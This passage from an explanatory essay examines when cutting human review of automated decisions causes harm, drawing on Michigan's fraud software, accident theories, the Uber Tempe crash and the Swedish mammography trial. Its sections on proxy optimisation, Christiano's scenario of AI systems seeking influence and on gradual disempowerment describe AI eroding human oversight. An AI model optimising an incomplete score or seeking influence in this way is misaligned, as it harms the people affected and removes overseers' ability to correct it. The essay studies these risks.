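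The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,400 of the automated findings. These rates are much stronger evidence than a reversal rate on appeal, because the agency re-examined the findings whether or not the person had complained. They still overstate how many people owed nothing, because fraud requires intent and some claimants had been overpaid through an honest mistake. The second row also suggests that human involvement reduced errors but often failed to prevent them, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

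The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022, after Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the victims to sue for damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle their class action. By then, nine years after the launch, Michigan had a different governor. As with the agency whose cut looked good for two years, the cost did not have to be reported by the people who had reported the savings.

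### The capability trap

Errors that do come back can make it harder to restore the review. MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman called this problem the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). A team under pressure can produce more today by spending less time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of faults. The faults increase only later, and dealing with them takes up the time the team needs for prevention.

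Suppose a team in Ruth's agency has 100 hours a week. It spends 20 on prevention, such as finding out why the tool misreads paydays, 20 on correcting past errors and 60 on new cases. The manager then cuts prevention to zero, and the weekly hours needed for corrections rise by five each month.

| Months after the cut | Prevention | Corrections | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 60 |
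| 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 8 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 12 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

At first the team handles a third more new work, and the manager may conclude that it had been wasting time. By month 8 it handles a third less than it did originally. Going back to 20 hours of prevention would now cut the time for new cases further, from 40 hours to 20, and the benefit would take months to appear. A manager with a backlog will find that very hard to propose. She may also blame the staff for working too slowly, because she remembers that output rose when she last put pressure on them.

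The article's title refers to another reason why prevention gets less priority. If an analyst gets the tool corrected before a large employer moves its payday, no claimant loses her rent money and nobody hears about the correction. A colleague who clears 500 appeals after such a failure can cite that number in his appraisal.

Repenning and Sterman drew on about a decade of case studies in industrial companies. Plants at the chemical company DuPont, for example, spent more on maintenance than the best competitors but ran less reliably, because crews were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. In a 2002 article, they used interviews and company records to examine two improvement programmes at an American carmaker. The cases show in detail how the trap can develop, but not how common it is, and none involved decisions about people's benefits or claims.

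A broken pump stops the factory that neglected it, but most wrongly stopped benefits cause the agency no work. If only a tenth of the extra errors in the example came back, the time spent on corrections would grow by half an hour a month instead of five hours. For more than three years, the team would spend more time on new cases than it did before the cut. Its manager would escape the trap for most of that time, and the claimants would bear the other nine-tenths of the errors. In Michigan, much of the work came back later, when the agency had to re-examine 62,800 findings.

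## Organisational explanations of harm from optimisation

Long before agencies automated benefit decisions, researchers who study industrial accidents asked why organisations with trained staff, written rules and several layers of safety equipment still lost ferries and spacecraft. They attribute these accidents to how the organisations work. More recently, computer scientists have looked for causes of harm in the goals that organisations give their software.

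### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex if parts of the system can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see at the time. A system is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

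An employer's choice of payday and an agency's rule about calendar months are harmless separately, but together they stop Ruth's rent money. Requiring a caseworker to approve each decision loosens the coupling, because no decision takes effect until she approves it. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions, so he would expect some new failures if the agency bought a second tool to check the first.

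Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley challenged this pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which are complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let junior staff halt an operation. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that the original theory covers few accidents and that complexity and tight coupling are hard to measure. He later argued that ordinary management failures explain even the Three Mile Island accident.

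Perrow's theory also cannot explain why the agency cut its human reviews from twenty minutes to two. It can explain why a tool fails in surprising ways, but Perrow would expect normal accidents in a generously funded agency too.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in a booster rocket had let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for any. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how the engineers came to accept this damage. They analysed it, concluded that there was still enough margin, and saw the next flight return safely. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted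 instead of with the original design.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Most of the managers had followed NASA's procedures and documented their reasoning, so she rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Unlike decoupling, in which practice departs from the rule, this was a change in the standard itself, so an auditor checking for compliance could have found very little wrong.

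Something similar could happen in Ruth's agency. During a flu outbreak, a manager lets 3 percent of the recommended stops through without review, and nobody complains. In a busy month she allows 5 percent, then 8. If Vaughan is right, the agency's files should contain a series of such exceptions, each slightly larger than the last and each with a sensible reason.

Perrow criticised Vaughan's emphasis on culture because he thought it obscured an exercise of power. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers reversed the advice after NASA objected. If Vaughan is right, staff need to keep comparing current practice with the original standard, but if Perrow is right, that won't help unless they can also stop a launch.

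### Rasmussen's drift towards the limit

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives cost pressure a more direct role. He describes people as working within three limits, beyond which the organisation fails financially, the workload is more than staff will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways of working to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures push the work towards the safety limit. Because staff constantly try small variations, the work can drift there without anyone deciding that it should.

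Organisations usually have several defences against an accident. If one weakens, the others still prevent the accident, which makes the drift hard to notice. How much one person can safely relax a defence therefore depends on what people in other departments have already done.

Suppose three people in Ruth's agency can catch an error before it does lasting harm: the clerk who checks incoming data, the caseworker and the appeals official. Assume that no error can bypass any of them, that each catches 80 percent of the errors that reach them, and that their mistakes are independent. Each of their departments then cuts costs, which lowers each person's catch rate to 40 percent.

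| Departments that have cut their checks | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| One | 24 |
| Two | 72 |
| All three | 216 |

The first cut adds 16 missed errors and the last adds 144, although the departments each saved the same amount. The head of the third department may correctly point out that the same cut did little harm elsewhere.

Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987, after it left port with its bow doors open. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

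Rasmussen also explains why investigators so often blame an individual. Staff can't follow every rule exactly and still get their work done, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, an investigator will easily find somebody who broke a rule, even if colleagues did the same every day. Without that person's mistake, a different one might have caused the accident later. Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns help only while they last, and recommends making the limits visible and letting staff practise working near them.

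The abstract of *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This suggests that Rasmussen's idea is coherent, but a simulation built on his assumptions can't show that real organisations behave this way. His reasoning has a more serious problem, which is that it draws largely on disasters. Accident investigators will nearly always find earlier savings, while organisations that made the same savings safely don't get investigated. The aircraft carriers studied at Berkeley also stayed within safe limits for years, although a navy can't go bankrupt and so faces less of the commercial pressure Rasmussen describes.

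### The goal as the cause

Accident researchers usually take an organisation's goals for granted and study what people do under pressure to meet them. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) examine the goals themselves in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. They are concerned with the harm to other people and their surroundings when a system is optimised for its provider. They argue that making the algorithm fair is a limited response, because it relies on the provider to fix the problem and may leave out anything that isn't in the model.

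Suppose a benefits agency serves equal numbers of women and men, and wrongly stops the benefits of 3 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men. If it made both rates 2 percent, just as many people would lose their rent money. Their landlords and children also suffer, but they don't appear in the data.

Overdorf and colleagues want people to have "protective optimization technologies", or ways to push back against a system from outside. Some residents near Washington, for example, reported false accidents to a navigation app to keep commuters off their street. A related paper, *POTs* (2018), acknowledges that such tactics can also shift harm onto other people. The commuters may drive down someone else's street instead. People also have to know what the system is optimising before they can resist it, and Ruth doesn't know that the agency counts wages by calendar month.

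*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines the value judgements involved in setting up an optimisation problem, such as whose interests to include and how to represent them. Ruth's agency could limit wrongful stops to 1,000 a month, or it could count each one as a cost of £300. The limit puts no penalty on the first 1,000, while the cost allows any number as long as each saves more than £300. This choice determines how many people lose their rent money, though an engineer may regard it as technical. The paper suggests documenting such choices, which would at least let outsiders challenge them.

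In *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue that AI worsens the problem that Goodhart's law describes, because most AI systems work by optimising a metric. One of their examples is the English health service's four-hour target for emergency departments, which led some hospitals to keep patients waiting in ambulances outside. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, outside audits and accounts from the people affected.

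However, Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied the same target and found that waiting times had fallen dramatically. They found no evidence that hospitals had neglected other care. Optimising an incomplete measure can evidently do some good, so a useful theory has to specify when it does harm.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical answer. In their model, a person sets a goal for a machine, under these assumptions:

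- The person values several goods and always prefers more of each.
- The goods draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- The machine's score counts only some of the goods, and having more of any counted good raises it.
- Each good has a minimum level.
- The machine raises the score as far as it can, and nobody changes the goal.

The first theorem is that if the process settles, every good omitted from the score ends at its minimum. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by reducing that good slightly and using the freed resources for a counted one, so the process would not have settled.

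This isn't necessarily bad, because the gain in the counted goods may be worth more than the loss. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or make the person worse off. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because each further gain in a counted good is worth less while the loss of the omitted good continues. Under these conditions, for any level of total value, however low, the machine will eventually go below it if the minimum of an omitted good is low enough.

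As an example with two goods, suppose the caseworkers in Ruth's agency have 60 hours a day between them to divide between speed, closing ten cases an hour, and care, looking for errors. Both have diminishing returns, since staff deal first with the most urgent cases and the most suspicious recommendations. Let the total value be the square root of the hours spent on speed plus the square root of the hours spent on care. The agency's score counts only closed cases.

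| Hours on speed | Hours on care | Cases closed (the score) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 200 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 300 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 600 | 7.7 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, so a manager who tests the new target for a short time will conclude that it works. After 300 cases the value starts to fall, and it falls most when the last ten hours are taken from care. If care mattered only a fifth as much, the agency would end up better off, with the value rising from 4.6 in the first row to 7.7 in the last, even though no hours would be left for care.

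Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the community's well-being, but optimises only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then falls, whichever two of the four the platform optimises.

In the earlier multitask model, a caseworker with a speed bonus still did some careful work because she cared about it. The machine in this model has no such motive, so an agency that replaces caseworkers with software may lose a safeguard it never wrote down, because staff provided it without being asked.

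The theorem also depends on the goal staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes can keep improving if the person regularly updates the score to count the goods that matter most at the time. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change things faster than the person can react. In the example, a manager would have to intervene at about 300 cases. But if few claimants appeal and another department pays for the appeals, she will see the number of closed cases rise to 600 and have no reason to intervene.

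Managers can't list everything they value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to writing contracts, which can't cover everything either. But even a score that includes the real goal can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a simple example that a small reward for an intermediate step can be enough to cause this. Suppose a caseworker earns 20 points for a correct decision, which takes 40 days, and one point for a letter asking for more evidence, which takes a day. She earns half a point a day by deciding cases and one point a day by writing letters, so she scores highest if she only writes letters and never decides a case.

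### From one agency to the whole economy

Some writers on AI risk expect this to happen across society. In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning improves people's ability to achieve goals they can measure more than goals they can't. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. He predicted that as companies and governments rely more on machine learning, their results will look good while people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening. The second part of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but the first part doesn't depend on this.

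*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies have so far stayed roughly in line with people's interests because people influence the economy and the state. People do this directly when they vote or choose what to buy, and indirectly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. If AI does most of the work, people will have less money with which to influence companies, and governments will depend on them less.

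Competition speeds up the loss of human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that maintain strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage to those that let AI decide. They also expect problems in one part of society to spread to others, because companies can use their profits from AI to influence politics. People could eventually lose control of their future permanently, even without a sudden takeover by AI.

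The theorem can't support a claim this broad. An economy has no single score, and a company can attract customers by offering a good that its rivals neglect. An insurer that reviewed claims carefully might win business from one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this works only while customers have money to spend. That reply assumes AI will replace most human labour, a much stronger assumption than a caseworker having too little time.

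Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. He says it includes only feedback that makes the danger worse, and shows society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. He borrows a historian of war's comparison that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

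That criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss the forces that protect people and argue that AI will weaken them. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software give some support to both sides. Courts, journalists and victims eventually stopped these schemes, as Jedlička would expect, but it took years. The people who stopped them worked in institutions that still depended on human labour, so these cases can't show what would happen if institutions no longer depended on it.

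### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018, mentioned earlier as a possible moral crumple zone, is a smaller but much better documented test case. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when the test car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash and described what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

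| Seconds before impact | Software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second |
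| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car gently |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere but at a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms, and expected the operator to take over in an emergency. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

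The operator looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, about five months before the crash. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her to pay attention.

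Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator in the Tempe crash before the crash happened.

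Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was responsible for safety but had no background in managing it. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

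### How well the theories fit

The crash has some features of a normal accident, because the changing classifications, the missing location history and the suppressed braking combined within six seconds. But Uber could have foreseen the basic danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and it trained operators to handle this.

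There is less evidence for Vaughan's theory. Driving with one operator may have come to seem safe because nothing had gone wrong, but the NTSB doesn't describe a series of warning signs that engineers analysed and judged acceptable. When Uber discovered operators using phones, it treated this as individual misconduct.

Rasmussen's account fits the Uber case best. Uber weakened several defences to avoid radar interference, prevent false alarms and run more cars, and each of these reasons made sense separately. The NTSB says the loss of the second operator mattered more because the technical defences had already been reduced. The pressure seems to have been for more testing and not simply for lower wages, but the two are closely related because the same staff could now cover twice as many hours of driving.

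The theorem would apply if Uber had judged its test programme by the number of cars or miles and left safety out of the score. This is plausible, but the NTSB doesn't mention such a target in its account of the change.

### A faulty tool, a careless person or too few resources

Faulty software is the simplest explanation for the crash, but it explains only why the car didn't stop by itself, not why the human backup failed too. Uber's own simulation showed that with software from September 2018, the car would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. Uber put a person in the car because developers expect experimental software to fail sometimes.

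The operator was clearly at fault, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But if she were the main cause, replacing her should have removed most of the danger, and the 18 violations that Uber found with so few checks suggest that it might not have. Uber could have tested this by watching a random sample of its own recordings from before and after the change to one operator. Phone use that was rare and limited to a few people in both periods would point to individual wrongdoing, but if it became common once operators were alone, the change would be a better explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

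There is also a reasonable argument for Uber's decision to use one operator per car. Every organisation has to limit its checks, a second operator in every car costs money, and testing more cars might make the software safer sooner. The crash doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, but limiting checks responsibly requires estimating what each one prevents. Evidence of a responsible decision would include a risk assessment written before the change, a record of how Uber used the staff time it freed, and a plan to reverse the decision if operators became less attentive. The NTSB found that Uber lacked adequate procedures for assessing such risks. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds.

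Ruth's agency could tell these explanations apart more easily because it makes so many decisions. It could assign cases at random to two offices that use the same tool, give one office twelve minutes per case and the other three minutes, and later have experts fully re-examine a random sample of decisions.

- If both offices make the same number of mistakes, extra time doesn't help, and the agency should improve the tool or the information that caseworkers see.
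- If a few caseworkers in each office make most of the mistakes, the agency should look at their training and conduct.
- If the office with three minutes makes many more mistakes across all its staff, lack of time is the main cause.

The third result would still fit both gradual drift and deliberate rationing. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know when the three-minute limit began and what the people who set it knew. Managers who had rationed deliberately could produce an estimate of the mistakes they expected and explain why they had accepted them. If the limit arose through drift, the investigator would probably find that nobody had chosen it.

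## When less human review is justified

Cutting review can help claimants as well as the budget. Suppose Ruth's agency runs the two-office experiment, and the office that spends three minutes per case makes no more mistakes than the one that spends twelve. The extra nine minutes then don't protect anyone, and the agency could use them to answer the phone or hear appeals faster.

### Inconsistency and delay

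Human decisions depend a good deal on who makes them. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of asylum decisions in the United States by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 88 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 percent. A fixed rule would at least treat identical files the same way. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) questions the assumption that human control is inherently less risky, because a person who is ill, badly trained or badly managed may be less predictable than software.

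Predictability is of little use when the decisions are wrong, and Ruth's agency makes the wrong decision whenever a payday moves. But an engineer can correct that rule once for all claimants, while a court with inconsistent judges has to work with each judge separately.

Review also takes time, and people can suffer while they wait. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply for help with their rent, and the tool would pay 980 of them at once and wrongly refuse 20. The agency instead has caseworkers review every application first, which takes a month. If a month without the money costs each person £300, the delay costs the 980 a total of £294,000. The caseworkers catch 16 of the 20 wrong refusals, so each correction would have to save someone more than £18,000 on average to make up for the wait.

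The agency can avoid most of this loss by paying the 980 immediately and reviewing only the refusals. When it considers stopping an existing benefit, it can keep paying until a caseworker has reviewed the file. Because payments can continue during that review, delay is a weak reason to skip it, though it is a strong reason not to hold up money that people will almost certainly get.

### When a reviewer makes a good tool worse

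A reviewer can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one, as the recruiters using the 85 percent accurate tool often did. If more of her changes are wrong than right, she increases the number of errors, though her review can still help if the errors she removes are more serious than the ones she adds.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well they performed together. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations so that experiments with different performance measures can be compared.

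| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

The last figure could be due to chance. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the caseworker does in Ruth's agency.

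One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying pictures of birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, while people classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers help least where the AI most outperforms them, which supports the conclusion of Athey and colleagues that a nearly perfect AI should decide alone.

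These experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative systems, *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. This second gap is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

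AI agents did most of the work for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably covers few of the newest models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors gained little from a tool that outperformed them. Diagnosing written cases, they scored 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. With real patients, however, someone first has to decide what goes into the written summary.

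Accuracy is also only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, including justifying decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected and making someone accountable. Ruth may want to explain her two paydays to a person even if the software would have reached the right answer. That is a good reason to give her someone to contact, but it doesn't require a caseworker to read the file of every person who has no complaint.

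### The Swedish breast screening trial

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, while programmes are short of staff. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could make many second readings unnecessary.

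Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), though the false alarms are calculated here from the paper's figures. The last row comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and covers cancers that doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

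| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings took longer because the researchers had to follow every woman for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

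The difference in missed cancers, 82 with AI-supported reading against 93 with standard reading, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although the university's headline reads "fewer missed cancer cases". The researchers set out to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than 20 percent. The rate of cancers between screenings was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its target, but the result doesn't exclude an increase of 10 percent.

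It is also unclear how much the women gained from the additional cancers found. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Radiologists would have found some of the other 65 or so at a later screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need.

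Even so, MASAI is much better evidence for cutting human review than the organisations in earlier sections had. The control group shows what would have happened without the cut. The researchers counted missed cancers as well as false alarms, so they could not have made the results look good by raising or lowering the threshold for calling women back. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and two still read the highest-risk ones. Robodebt's managers, by contrast, launched their online system without properly evaluating the pilots.

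The trial doesn't show that radiologists could stop reading low-risk images, or that dropping the second reading would have been safe without the software, because the software's marks may have helped the remaining reader. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. Study leader Kristina Lång calls adoption "a rather low bar", since it mainly requires adding software to existing systems. A region that adds the software without tracking later cancers will get the saving, but it won't know whether its results match the trial's.

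Evidence can sometimes support removing the specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 900-person trial of software that checks people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reviewing the result. The software detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the condition, meeting targets set in advance. Whether it is acceptable to miss about one case in eight depends partly on how many cases would go undetected for lack of a specialist.

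### Amazon's alternative to constant approval

An organisation may also want to drop a review because it has stopped working. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, made this argument about AI agents in a 2026 interview with The Register. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day and misses a real emergency after weeks of false ones.

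Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the activity log shows whom it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if she didn't approve the specific action. Amazon also prohibits certain destructive actions and limits each agent's permissions.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets out a related plan in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. People would still make the final decision on actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions. For other actions, a company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record is good, staff can move from approving actions in advance to checking them afterwards, and eventually to no review. They can require approval again if results get worse.

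Neither source gives measurements, and the AWS post also promotes the company's own products for running agents. Still, Brandwine's description fits the research on approval fatigue, and it is sensible to save people's attention for decisions that matter. The AWS plan could go wrong, though, if reviewers are already tired. A reviewer who approves everything will always agree with the agent, and a manager may take this as evidence that the agent no longer needs her review, when only a record of how its decisions turned out can show that.

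Such a record is easier to keep at Amazon, where staff will notice an outage and can find out which agent caused it, than at Ruth's agency, where staff never learn of most errors.

### Conditions for a justified cut

Under the earlier cost formula, reducing human review is justified if a review costs more than the average loss it prevents (p × d × L), as long as L includes losses outside the organisation.

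The manager has to measure p, the chance of an error, in actual use. Green's proposed tests before launch are useful, but real claimants may differ from the test cases, and staff may use the tool in unexpected ways. Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its moderators comes from the company's own tests, so it can't replace an independent check of live decisions.

L depends on whether the organisation can reverse the harm, and whether people can get it to do so. Suppose the agency has corrected the payday rule, and now only 5 percent of its recommended stops are wrong. It wants to remove the £8 review, which catches 80 percent of these errors. A claimant who wins a quick appeal loses £20, and the appeal costs the agency £100. A claimant who never gets the decision corrected loses £300.

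| Wrong stops quickly corrected on appeal | Average loss per wrong stop | Loss prevented by an £8 review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £282 | £11.30 |
| 50% | £210 | £8.40 |
| 90% | £138 | £5.50 |

The agency can justify cutting the review only if appeals quickly correct more than about 56 percent of the wrong stops. Because only one claimant in ten appeals, it should keep the review, even though the tool is now much better.

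Some losses, such as a family losing its home, are too large to put right with a refund six months later. If a wrong stop did £100,000 of harm on average, the £8 review would be worth keeping unless fewer than one in 10,000 recommended stops were wrong. The agency would need a great deal of evidence to show an error rate that low.

### What 300 correct decisions can prove

A random audit, a full check of decisions drawn at random whether or not anyone complained, can provide such evidence. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is

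(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. An agency that finds none can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. If the auditors find a single error, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

| Random cases, all correct | Error rate is below about | Errors still possible in a million decisions |
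|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

This is much more informative than appeals, which narrowed the share of wrong skilled-nursing denials only to between 17 and 99 percent. It is also much cheaper than reviewing every decision. If a full audit costs £40 a case, auditing 300 cases costs £12,000, while reviewing all one million decisions at £8 each would cost £8 million.

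But proving that errors are extremely rare is expensive. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 recommended stops is wrong, the agency would need to audit about 30,000 of them and find no errors. In the earlier example, it had 29,600 recommended stops among a million decisions, so even auditing every stop would fall slightly short. When someone could lose her home because of a mistake, keeping the review may be cheaper than proving it unnecessary.

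The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch 80 percent of errors and find none in 300 cases, the limit is about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. If they only glance at the tool's summary and catch 10 percent, the limit is 10 percent, the same as for an audit of 30 cases that catches every error.

### Errors that an audit can miss

An audit of 300 cases will usually miss a rare but severe error. If one decision in 10,000 makes a family homeless, a million decisions would include about 100 such errors, but the sample has only a 3 percent chance of including one. The auditors also count every error equally, so an error rate of 1 percent could mean that the people affected were underpaid by a few pounds or that they lost their homes.

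Small groups are a similar problem. Suppose 0.2 percent of claimants work for employers that have moved their payday, and the tool gets every one of their cases wrong. The agency would have a 55 percent chance of finding no errors in its sample, while 2,000 people lost their money. Even the recommended stops are a small group, so a sample of 300 from all decisions would include only about nine of them. The agency should sample the stops separately and do the same for any other group it has reason to worry about, though it can't do this for a group that nobody has thought of.

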